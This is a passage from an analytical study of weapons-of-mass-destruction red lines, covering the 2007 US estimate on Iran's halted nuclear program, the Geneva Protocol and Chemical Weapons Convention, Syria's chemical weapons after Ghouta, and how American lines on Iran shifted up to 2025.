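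Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 and made significant progress installing centrifuges during 2007, although the agencies thought it still had serious trouble running them. According to Phillips, about 3,000 were operating at Natanz and 54,000 were planned. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching, and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The Bush administration was campaigning for more sanctions over these same centrifuges.

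So American policy was aimed at Iran's capability, while the first sentence of the Estimate was about Iran's decision to build a weapon. The two did not have to conflict, and the agencies did report the continuing enrichment further down. But anyone who read only the opening could easily conclude that the problem behind the sanctions had gone away in 2003. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a CIA-published study of the affair, finds that the summary never explained the key fact that the supply of fissile material, not the design of the weapon, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

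The definition is defensible. Analysts who want to know whether a country has decided to build a bomb have to set aside work it might be doing for other reasons, such as declared enrichment. If they had counted Natanz as part of a weapons program simply because it could serve one, they would have assumed the decision they were trying to establish. The mistake was to use a broad phrase in the first sentence and define it narrowly in a footnote.

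### Rewriting the Estimate

The agencies wrote that sentence with their earlier failure on Iraq in mind. The White House had used their 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to make its case for war. American forces found no such weapons, and a presidential commission later called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about them. The National Intelligence Council then made the organizations that collect intelligence formally review their own sources, and it began to explain terms such as "high confidence".

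The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its view of Iran. Some members of Congress feared that the administration was preparing for another war, and Congress also required an estimate by law. According to Treverton, a nearly final draft reached the council's chairman, Thomas Fingar, in early June 2007. It essentially repeated the 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons.

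Then new intelligence arrived. Fingar delayed the Estimate, which annoyed those waiting for it, while analysts checked the new reports against the old ones and reconsidered both. A particular worry was that Iran had planted the information. The finished document had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other ways to read the new evidence. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, recalled that he kept two of the officials responsible in his office for several afternoons, demanded that they prove the findings, and was satisfied that they had.

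The heads of the agencies met on November 27 to approve the text and first agreed not to release any of it. They thought most of it confirmed earlier estimates, with the halt as the one major exception, so they put the halt first. New rules on analysis also required them to draw attention to any changed judgment. Putting the halt first made sense for the intended readers, a small group of senior officials who already knew all about Natanz.

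### Release and reaction

The key judgments became public six days later. President Bush had decided over the weekend to release them, mainly because he expected a leak and wanted the news stories to have the facts. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, worried that members of Congress would compare the new estimate with the 2005 one, whose conclusion was already public, and accuse the administration of hiding the change. Fingar also thought there was a better reason to release them, because the United States had used its intelligence for years to persuade other governments to act against Iran and owed them the correction.

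The Estimate had been written for specialists, and by then it was too late to rewrite it for a wider audience. Hadley, who called the affair "a Greek tragedy", said he couldn't redraft the text because Congress would have compared the public version with the classified one and alleged manipulation. The Estimate was released with its opening sentence unchanged.

When Hadley briefed the press, he began with Iran's secret weapons program. Reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years and why the president had exaggerated the threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory". Bush later wrote that the momentum for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. He quoted the journalist David Sanger, who observed that the Estimate had relieved the same pressure that, according to the Estimate, had led Iran to halt the program.

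In the same memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that the Estimate had also tied his hands militarily. He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that, according to his own intelligence agencies, had no active weapons program. The Estimate was not his only reason for not attacking, since he also doubted whether a strike would work and worried about the new government in Iraq. Still, it made force much harder to justify in public, although Iran's centrifuges were as capable as they had been the week before. Bush had never promised to limit his threats to a decision to build, but once his agencies reported that Iran was not building a bomb, the public debate treated that decision as the test for using force.

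### The critics and the analysts

Phillips collected most of the objections within six weeks of the release. The central one was that the agencies had used a definition that excluded the danger. James Schlesinger, a former head of the CIA and of the Defense and Energy departments, called fissile material "the long pole in the tent" of any nuclear program, the part that takes longest. Phillips suggested that Iran might have paused weaponization as a matter of scheduling, because it already had a workable design and wanted to master enrichment first.

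People less hostile to the Estimate accepted much of this. Squassoni also called fissile material the biggest technical hurdle, and reported that analysts generally assume a state can finish weaponization within six months of having it. But the critics made weaponization sound too easy. Phillips noted that American scientists never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. That bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, which is much simpler than the implosion design that inspectors investigated in Iran. The Americans did test implosion before using it in war. Brewer and Miller's later estimate that Iran would need a year or two to build a missile warhead also suggests that the pause set Iran back.

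Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, objected that the key judgments were worded with too much certainty and blurred the line between estimates and conjecture. He also disputed the agencies' explanation for the halt, which credited "international scrutiny and pressure" and did not mention military force. By autumn 2003 American forces had overthrown the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan, on either side of Iran, and Kissinger asked whether Iran's leaders had concluded that they had to be careful. Phillips argued that there had been little serious pressure at the time apart from military force.

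The cause of a halt matters because it affects how long the halt will last. If Iran stopped because it feared an invasion, it had less reason to continue the halt by 2008, when American forces were tied down in Iraq and Afghanistan. The seized documents haven't settled why Iran stopped. Arnold and colleagues list four possible reasons without choosing between them: fear of invasion, the arrival of inspectors at Natanz, the opening of talks with Britain, France and Germany, and leaks from Khan's network.

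Some critics suspected the analysts' motives. John Bolton, a former Bush administration official, argued that they had either meant to influence policy, which was not their job, or had failed to notice how explosive their first sentence was. Treverton considers this overheated "but not wrong", at least about the sentence. His evidence fits the second possibility better. The agencies had initially decided not to publish the Estimate, and people trying to stop a war would be unlikely to agree to keep their best argument secret.

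Fingar replied that most readers had ignored the rest of the text. As he saw it, the Estimate contained serious charges against Iran. The agencies were now more confident that Iran had run a secret weapons program and had lied about it to inspectors and European negotiators, and they had not changed their estimate of when Iran could have the uranium. They also wrote, in the second half of the opening sentence, that Iran was keeping its option open. The analysts could cite months of checking in answer to the suspicion that the story was planted, though checking cannot entirely rule out a good deception.

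They had less of an answer to the question of how soon the agencies would learn that Iran had restarted its program. The agencies had taken four years to learn that Iran had halted it, and the National Intelligence Council itself was not sure that it would detect a restart quickly. For a government relying on a line at the decision to build, this is a more serious problem than the wording of the Estimate's first sentence, because another four-year delay could be longer than Iran needed to finish a bomb.

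### Testing the halt against later evidence

The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in December 2015. It assessed that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some activities took place afterwards, but not as part of a coordinated effort, and the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. The later work included computer modeling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, which the agency described as incomplete and fragmented. That period includes mid-2007, when the American agencies believed Iran had not restarted its program.

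The inspectors had limited evidence. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* says they mostly repeated what they had reported in 2011 because they lacked new information or meaningful answers from Iran. The inspectors wrote that Iran's changes at Parchin since 2012 had seriously undermined their ability to verify what had happened there.

Much more evidence appeared in April 2018, when Netanyahu announced that Israel had removed part of a secret nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which its officials thought was a fifth of the archive. Iran denied that the material was genuine. Arnold and colleagues, a Harvard group, went to Israel in January 2019 for a briefing by intelligence officials. They saw only selected documents, and none of them spoke Farsi or was an expert in authentication.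 They were still persuaded that the archive was genuine, because the material was detailed and fit what was already public.

If the documents are authentic, Iran's leaders decided in the late 1990s to manufacture nuclear weapons. They approved and funded a plan, Project AMAD, for five warheads and an underground test. By the time they ordered work to stop in late 2003, Iran had completed a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture the weapon, although it had hardly any centrifuges running. The 2007 Estimate was therefore right that Iran had run a weapons program under government direction. The inspectors were wrong to conclude in 2015 that the work never went beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

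The order to stop was only partial. Arnold and colleagues report that the program's leaders closed the large, identifiable facilities but continued research to fill technical gaps, some of it openly with a civilian explanation and the rest in secret.

*Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, describes how Iranian officials planned to hide continuing weapons work. A technical committee for the warhead project met eight times in August and September 2003. One participant defined the open activities as those "that could be explained as part of something else". Another insisted that staff numbers would not fall. In October the head of the program, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, wrote that the general aim was to announce the closure of Project AMAD and continue special activities under the title of scientific development. Albright and colleagues conclude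 that the American agencies were wrong in 2007 to judge that Iran had halted its weapons program and had not restarted it. They add that Britain, France, Germany and Israel had believed all along that the work was continuing on a smaller scale.

Arnold and colleagues draw the milder conclusion from the same archive that the major activities did stop. The two groups disagree partly over how much work must end before a program can be called "halted". The footnote's definition covered design and weaponization work of any size, so continued research on a warhead means the halt was incomplete by the agencies' own standard. The first sentence of the Estimate was too categorical. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were closer to the truth in having only moderate confidence that the halt covered everything.

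The archive doesn't show that the program continued unchanged, either. The minutes record what people planned in 2003, which doesn't prove what they did in 2007, and the documents largely end in the mid-2000s. Iran had dug a tunnel at Parchin for making uranium weapon parts and had bought the equipment, but had not installed it when the order came. Ending an effort to manufacture bombs was a real change, and the agencies were right to report it, but they were probably too confident that nothing was left.

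The archive is more discouraging about detection. Iran's leaders made the kind of decision that is supposed to trigger this red line, but the document recording it became public only about twenty years later, after a burglary. The United States and others believed they knew the program well. American and Israeli intelligence knew about the tunnel but did not recognize it as a nuclear site. Yet according to Arnold and colleagues, intelligence agencies and inspectors had uncovered nearly all of Iran's work on producing fissile material. They were much better at finding the plants than at learning what Iran had decided to do with them.

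### Decisions without a clear date

Iran made a formal decision that set a budget and a number of warheads. Other governments have left much less evidence of a decision. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Levite and Dalton think it probably did not begin making a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil prepared two shafts for nuclear tests, never used them, and sealed them in 1990. A government with a red line on the decision to build would have struggled to say when India crossed it, or whether Brazil ever did.

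A state may also decide to build a weapon earlier than expected. Most states commit once their experts have a design and the material is available or nearly available. Arnold and colleagues find it puzzling that Iran committed with no working centrifuges, and suggest that help from Khan's network may have given its leaders confidence. An outside government that began looking for signs of a decision only after Iran could enrich uranium would have started years too late.

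Senior officials also do not make all the relevant choices. Levite and Dalton warn that technical staff may go beyond what officials have authorized or even know about. Leaders can be misinformed about their own programs. Iraq's scientists, for example, appear to have promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible. An intercepted conversation between engineers, however confident they are, might therefore reveal little about what the government has decided, and ministers recorded discussing the program might be wrong about what the engineers are doing.

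A different problem arises when a government reverses its decision. Suppose the United States had threatened in the 1990s to attack if Iran ordered a bomb, and had learned of the order only in 2007, along with the news that Iran had stopped most of the work four years before. An attack would have punished Iran after it had largely backed down, and would have taught other governments that there was little point in backing down. Holding back would have left Iran with a finished design and an experienced staff. The threat would have needed a rule for this case from the start, such as requiring Iran to admit to the old work and let inspectors examine it.

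Because leaders' intentions are so hard to read, Levite and Dalton would have intelligence agencies pay closer attention to weaponization, delivery systems and military preparations, and use what they find to help set red lines. The threat would then apply to specified activities, such as casting uranium metal or testing an implosion system, whether or not anyone had given an order to build a weapon. Such a red line would be easier to enforce because a government could name the activities in advance, but the rival would also learn what to hide or disguise. Iran's committee was already doing this in 2003, when it went through the warhead project and separated the work it could explain from the work it could not.

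## Lines drawn on use

A government that draws its red line at use lets its rival build and store a weapon, and threatens to respond only if the rival uses it. The government can detect a gas attack from casualties, witnesses and chemical traces, without having to find hidden workshops or guess what leaders have ordered. A threat to punish such an attack also wins more support abroad than a threat over enrichment that a treaty may allow, because most governments condemn gas attacks. The government can also give its rival a simple assurance that it won't punish it for weapons left in storage.

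A line on use works through fear of retaliation. The rival must expect to lose more than it would gain by attacking, so the victim, or somebody willing to act for the victim, must be able to hit back. An army that loses a battalion to gas can still fight the next day. Nuclear powers spend heavily on submarines and other forces that would survive a nuclear strike, because a country that lost its capital and its whole arsenal could not fight back. A line on use therefore suits weapons whose first use the victim can survive and retaliate against, although retaliation cannot save the people killed in the first attack.

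The history of gas warfare suggests that restraint depends heavily on whether the other side can retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could respond in kind. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other's troops. Fear of retaliation was probably not the only reason, since gas also hinders an advancing army, but the pattern is hard to explain without that fear.

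### From banning use to banning possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first lasting treaty on these weapons, banned only the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. Its parties could go on making and stockpiling both. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that diplomats wrote it as a contract between the parties. If one side broke it, the other could reply with the same weapons, and it didn't protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that hadn't joined. Many governments said so when they ratified. In effect they promised not to use gas first, and each party's stock of gas helped deter others from breaking that promise.

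The negotiators had first considered drawing the line at exports. At an arms-trade conference in Geneva in May 1925, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. He acknowledged that somebody would have to separate war gases from industrial ones, and that countries without a chemical industry would have no way to get a weapon their neighbors could make at home. Those countries saw little value in a trade ban unless everyone also gave up using gas. Italy's General de Marinis argued that banning trade mattered far less than banning use. The delegates dropped the export ban and signed the Protocol on June 17.

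By 1925, governments had been arguing about gas production for five years. In 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers concluded that limiting peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued the same year that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. He was right that a ban on use leaves states able to make the weapons, but the delegates in 1925 could agree on what a gas attack was and not on what counted as a gas factory.

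Later treaties banned the weapons themselves. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons under any circumstances, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans every stage from development to use, requires its parties to destroy any chemical weapons they have, and sets up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Zanders notes that under both conventions each state is bound whatever the others do, and that most governments have since withdrawn the reservations that let them retaliate in kind.

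A government that gives up its chemical weapons needs a way to be sure that its rivals have done the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the biological treaty, then ran a huge secret germ-weapons program for years after joining it.

### The purpose test

League committees eventually answered Burton's question about where to draw the line between war gases and industrial ones. They proposed judging a substance by what its holder intended to do with it. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and both conventions are based on it.

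The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains how the test works in the chemical treaty. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Because prohibition is the default, the treaty also covers poisons invented after 1993, which a fixed list of banned substances would have missed.

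Chlorine is the hard case because it is legal in a factory but becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to drop it on a town. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. The treaty includes lists of chemicals to focus inspections, but chlorine isn't on them. The Trench gives two reasons: the negotiators did not believe that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and the volumes are too large for any workable inspection system. The lists do not define what counts as a weapon, although Russia tends to emphasize them over the purpose test.

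Inspectors can measure a chemical but can't observe what its owner plans to do with it, so a ban on possession has the same problem as a red line on the decision to build. The condition on types and quantities helps with sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, because a tonne of it is strong evidence that it is meant as a weapon. The condition helps less with chlorine, because a cylinder meant for treating water looks just like one meant to be dropped from a helicopter. Other governments will often be able to prove a violation involving chlorine only after an attack, and in those cases the ban on possession gives them no more warning than the Geneva Protocol did.

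Quantity is an even less reliable guide with germs, because a small culture can grow into a large one. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who got germ warfare included in the Protocol, warned the 1925 conference that germ weapons were easier and cheaper to make than gas and could be made in complete secrecy. He also warned that an attacker could not confine them to a chosen area. A line that relies on surviving the first attack is therefore poorly suited to them.

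### Syria's two triggers

In July 2012, more than a year into Syria's civil war, a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman made remarks that many observers took as the first confirmation that the country had chemical weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had joined the Geneva Protocol, but Zanders reads the Protocol's text as not restraining a government fighting insurgents.

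On August 20 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the American military to keep those weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama answered that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He promised "enormous consequences" without naming any. He also said he could not let such weapons fall into the wrong hands.

So the statement had two triggers, and one of them, movement, came before use. Syria crossed neither line if it left its weapons where they were. A line on movement could have given some warning of an attack or a theft, and analysts can often see trucks in satellite images. But the same trucks could take shells to a safer depot, to the front or to an allied militia. The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* (2013) reports that officials soon narrowed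 the trigger. They accepted that Syria might move weapons to secure them, and objected only to large movements that left them open to capture. That was sensible, but it meant that American analysts had to judge why the trucks were moving as well as whether they were.

The trigger on use was less exact than it sounded, because "a whole bunch" did not specify what quantity of chemical weapons had to be moved or used. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and it responded with more help for the opposition.

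On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. The United States counted more than 1,000 dead, a figure repeated in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. To avert them, and under pressure from Russia, Syria agreed to join the OPCW and surrender its chemical weapons stockpile. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan.

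### A capability remedy for a breach of a use line

Syria had broken a rule against using chemical weapons, and the settlement took away its capability to use them. The original line had let Syria keep its weapons as long as it didn't use them, so the settlement demanded more. The new demand was also compellent, requiring Syria to act by set deadlines, whereas the original threat had been meant to deter an attack. The assurance changed too, because Syria would now avoid air strikes for Ghouta if it gave up its stockpile.

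There were good reasons to prefer removing the chemical weapons to a strike. A strike could have punished the government, but bombing the depots risked releasing the gas or leaving it for looters. Removal also addressed Obama's worry that the weapons could fall into the wrong hands, which retaliation for one attack would not have done.

Syria declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical agents, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. The stock included mustard gas and ingredients for the nerve agents sarin and VX. The last 8 percent left the port of Latakia on Danish and Norwegian ships in June 2014. A US Navy ship, the Cape Ray, neutralized the mustard gas and the main sarin ingredient. The work was supposed to finish by June 30, 2014, but the schedule slipped badly, as The Asian Age reported. A company in Texas destroyed the last of the declared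 stock, some 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, in January 2016. The deal also covered Syria's production sites, and OPCW's *First of 12 Chemical Weapon Production Facilities in Syria Destroyed* (2015) describes the destruction of an underground one in January 2015.

These figures cover only what Syria declared. The deaths in Ghouta were known without an inventory of Syria's weapons, but inspectors needed one to tell whether the stock was gone, and it came from the government that had hidden the program. The Christian Science Monitor's *Last of declared Syrian chemical weapons handed over* reported that on the day the last shipment left, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, said he could not be certain that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Syria had declared 26 sites. By January 2026, the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals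 renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

The attacks continued. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* quotes the OPCW's findings on Ltamenah in March 2017. A Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital's roof, affecting at least 30 people, and five days later a Syrian jet dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 60. The OPCW has also blamed the government for attacks on Kafr Zeita in 2016 and on Saraqib and Douma in 2018.

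Syria still had chlorine and sarin after the settlement, for different reasons. It could lawfully own chlorine for industry, so no removal plan would have taken it all. It should have had no sarin after 2014, so it had either hidden some or made more. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The find suggests that Syria had hidden sarin, though it doesn't rule out that Syria also made more.

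The removal of more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients is a likely reason that no later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of air strikes may be another. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, and it struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after the attack on Douma killed at least 40 people. The first strike, at least, did not stop the government from using gas on a smaller scale, since the Saraqib and Douma attacks came after it.

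Douma also shows that even when an attack is visible, who carried it out can be disputed. The three governments struck within a week, on their own intelligence. The OPCW named the Syrian government as the attacker in January 2023, almost five years later. Its finding on Kafr Zeita, published in January 2026, took more than nine years (OPCW 2026). Politics caused part of the delay. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* recounts that an earlier UN-OPCW team had implicated the government in four of the six incidents it investigated, and that Russia then vetoed the team's renewal. There was also real reason to ask who was responsible, because the government was not the only side with gas. SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group, attributes five of the 222 chemical attacks it has counted to the militant group ISIS. A government that enforces a red line on use has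 to choose between striking quickly on evidence that others may reject and waiting years for an international finding.

### When prevention has failed

Syria already had chemical weapons when Obama spoke, so it was too late to deter it from acquiring them. He could still try to deter Syria from using them or transferring them to others. Governments are often left with only these aims after their earlier red lines have failed.

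North Korea is the main nuclear example. President Clinton said in 1993 that the United States could not let it develop a bomb, and North Korea tested one in October 2006. On the day of the test, President George W. Bush gave a narrower warning that the United States would regard the transfer of nuclear weapons or material to other states or non-state groups as a grave threat and would hold North Korea fully accountable. The threat against use became blunter over time, and in its 2022 review of nuclear policy the Pentagon said that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would mean the end of the regime.

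In this fallback, the threat against use is stronger than the threat against transfer. Radar and satellites can trace a missile back to its launch site, and North Korea's rulers presumably want to survive. A transfer is much harder to detect because the plutonium for a bomb weighs only a few kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. If a terrorist group then used that plutonium in a bomb, investigators would have to work out where it came from before anyone could retaliate.

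North Korea's dealings with Syria tested the line on transfer within a year. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in the Syrian desert that, according to American intelligence, North Korea had helped to build. Washington did not punish North Korea for it and continued the nuclear talks. The warning had covered weapons and material, and a reactor is arguably neither. Much of the help also came before the warning. Even so, North Korea had learned that it could help another country build a reactor for making plutonium and face little penalty.

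Announcing a line on use early can weaken the lines against acquiring a weapon. In July 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States might extend a "defense umbrella" over its Persian Gulf partners if Iran acquired a bomb. She meant to persuade Iran that a bomb would gain it nothing. An Israeli minister, Dan Meridor, complained that it sounded as if the United States had already accepted a nuclear Iran, and Clinton had to explain that the policy of preventing one had not changed.

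## How American lines on Iran moved between capability and weapon

American presidents have promised for two decades to prevent an Iranian bomb, but they and their officials have disagreed about what Iran would have to do before the United States used force. At various times they have said that Iran must not enrich uranium, know how to make a weapon, be able to make one, or have one.

### Enrichment and "knowledge"

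In May 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice offered to join European talks with Iran once it had fully and verifiably suspended enrichment and reprocessing. The UN Security Council made suspension compulsory two months later. This was a strict line on latent capability, since it covered even the low-enriched uranium that power reactors use. Iran was already enriching on a small scale, so the line was compellent from the start. The announced penalty was sanctions, though President Bush repeatedly said that all options were on the table.

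Bush usually said that he would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. *Nuclear-Armed Iran Risks World War, Bush Says* (Stolberg, 2007) recalled his earlier statements that he would never "tolerate" a nuclear-armed Iran. On October 17, 2007, he drew the line much earlier, at the knowledge needed to make a weapon. A reporter asked whether he definitely believed that Iran wanted to build one. According to Iran Watch's *President George W. Bush Remarks on Iran at Press Conference (Excerpts)*, he answered that Iran wanted "the capacity, the knowledge" to do so. He added that anyone interested in avoiding World War III ought to be interested in keeping Iran from having that knowledge.

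Knowledge works poorly as a red line because inspectors can't measure it and bombing a laboratory doesn't erase what its staff know. If the archive that Israel later seized is authentic, Iran also had a good deal of this knowledge already, since its engineers had completed a weapon design by 2003. The day after Bush's remark, the White House made clear that it wasn't a threat. The Financial Express' *Bush made 'rhetorical point' in warning of WW III* reported that his press secretary, Dana Perino, said he "wasn't making any declarations."

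Bush may have chosen the word because of new intelligence. The White House later acknowledged that the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, had told Bush in August that Iran's weapons program might be suspended. By October it was risky to say Iran was building a weapon, but Bush could still say it wanted to know how to build one. On December 4, the day after the intelligence agencies published their judgment that Iran had halted the program, he said Iran would be dangerous if it had the knowledge to make a weapon.

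### The president's line and the Senate's in 2012

The Obama administration distinguished more clearly between capability and a weapon. In January 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said on CBS that Iran was not trying to develop a nuclear weapon but was trying to develop a nuclear capability. He said the American red line was "do not develop a nuclear weapon." In practice the United States used sanctions against Iran's pursuit of capability and reserved force for a weapon. In March Obama told AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, that his policy was to prevent Iran from "obtaining a nuclear weapon," not to contain a nuclear Iran.

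"Develop" and "obtain" could mean different things. A state starts developing a weapon when its engineers begin weaponization, which is close to the decision to build. It obtains one only when it has a finished device, and by then an attack may be too dangerous. Obama thought he would have time to act in between. He told *The Atlantic* that Iran could not get a weapon without giving the United States "a pretty long lead time" to see the attempt. If he was right, the choice of verb mattered little. But the agencies had taken four years to learn of the 2003 halt, which was a reason to doubt him.

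On September 22, 2012, the Senate voted 90 to 1 for a resolution that set an earlier line, declaring a vital national interest in preventing Iran from acquiring a "nuclear weapons capability." It also rejected any policy of containing an Iran with that capability. The House had passed a similar resolution in May by 401 to 11. The Senate resolution expressly did not authorize force and never became law.

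Rand Paul, the only senator to vote against the resolution, said that a vote for it was a vote for the concept of preemptive war. Critics outside the Senate objected to the word "capability," which the text left undefined. It could mean a set of finished parts, a stock of highly enriched uranium, or just centrifuges and trained physicists. On the loosest definition, Japan has a nuclear weapons capability, and in 2012 Iran arguably had one too. In January of that year, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had testified that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, so the central issue was its political will. A president who took the resolution literally might have had to conclude that Iran had already crossed the line on the day of the vote.

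The senators had reason to want an earlier line, because Iran was moving its most sensitive enrichment to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. A president who waited for a weapon might no longer be able to stop one by bombing. But the senators could have met this concern with a measurable trigger. Netanyahu's line at the UN five days later, whatever its other faults, was set at a stage of enrichment that inspectors could check.

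By that autumn Iran faced a UN demand to stop enriching uranium, a Senate resolution against its having a nuclear weapons capability, and a threat from President Obama over an actual weapon. Its leaders violated the UN demand every day while staying well short of Obama's line.

### A deal that covered two layers

In an interim agreement in November 2013, Obama gave up the goal of ending all Iranian enrichment. Iran reached the full deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. In return for sanctions relief, it accepted limits on its nuclear material and a ban on particular kinds of weaponization work.

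| What Iran accepted | Layer | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | Capability | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | Capability | 15 years |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | Capability | 10 years |
| No production or casting of uranium or plutonium metal | Weaponization | 15 years |
| No computer models of nuclear explosive devices | Weaponization | No end date |
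| No detonation systems or high-speed cameras suited to a nuclear device, unless the parties approved a non-nuclear use | Weaponization | No end date |
| No neutron sources driven by explosives | Weaponization | No end date |

The Obama administration put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The negotiators designed the limits on material to hold it at about a year for at least ten years. A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. The stock that Iran could keep would have saved it about 900, because it was already partly enriched. Each of the old centrifuges does about 0.9 units of work a year:

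(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

A year would give inspectors time to notice that Iran was breaking out, and other governments time to restore sanctions or prepare an attack.

The ban on weaponization work was useful, even though it didn't lengthen breakout time, because other governments would no longer have to prove that Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb. A computer model of a nuclear explosion, for example, would itself be a violation. The ban was an early version of the approach that Levite and Dalton favor, in which a red line names specific activities.

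The deal provided much better ways to verify its limits on material than its limits on weaponization work. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but the section on weaponization gave them no special right to declarations or visits. In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said his agency's tools for checking compliance with that section were limited. Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to check it at all, and the United States disagreed.

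This weakness would have mattered more with time. Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that by about the deal's thirteenth year, when Iran could have better centrifuges, its breakout time might shrink almost to zero. The main bans on weaponization would continue, so the deal would have gradually moved from a line on capability to a line on the decision to build, relying increasingly on the part that inspectors were least able to check. Its defenders could reply that ten or fifteen years was a long delay, and that the alternative in 2015 was a breakout time of a few months with no agreed limits.

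### From a year to two weeks

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits on nuclear material. When he announced the withdrawal, he cited the archive Israel had revealed the week before, which was evidence of a decision Iran had made two decades earlier. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, returning to the American demand of 2006.

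Iran kept to the limits for about another year. It exceeded the cap on its uranium stock in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. Meanwhile, American presidents still drew the line at a weapon. Trump said in January 2020 that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon while he was president, and in July 2022 President Biden signed a declaration with Israel promising never to allow Iran to acquire one.

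Breakout time had thus risen from two or three months before the deal to about a year under it, then fallen to one or two weeks by Blinken's July 2024 estimate. Building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would still take much longer, from several months to more than a year according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. Weaponization now took up most of the time between an order and a usable weapon. It is also the stage outsiders find hardest to observe, so although Biden's line had not moved, it depended far more on good intelligence than Obama's had.

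### The assessments before the strikes

The American agencies reported in November 2024 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. They also warned that it had done more work that would "better position it" to produce one, and that its uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen weapons.

Intelligence collected around the end of that year was more worrying. Iranian engineers were looking into a cruder weapon that would take months to build rather than a year or more, according to a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald. The officials who described this still believed Khamenei had not decided to build one.

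In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, also told the Senate that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. But she said no state without nuclear weapons had ever had so much enriched uranium. The agencies' written assessment for 2025 added that Khamenei was under growing pressure to reverse himself. Brewer quotes its finding that public debate had "emboldened nuclear weapons advocates" around him. So in the agencies' view, the chance that he would order a weapon was probably rising.

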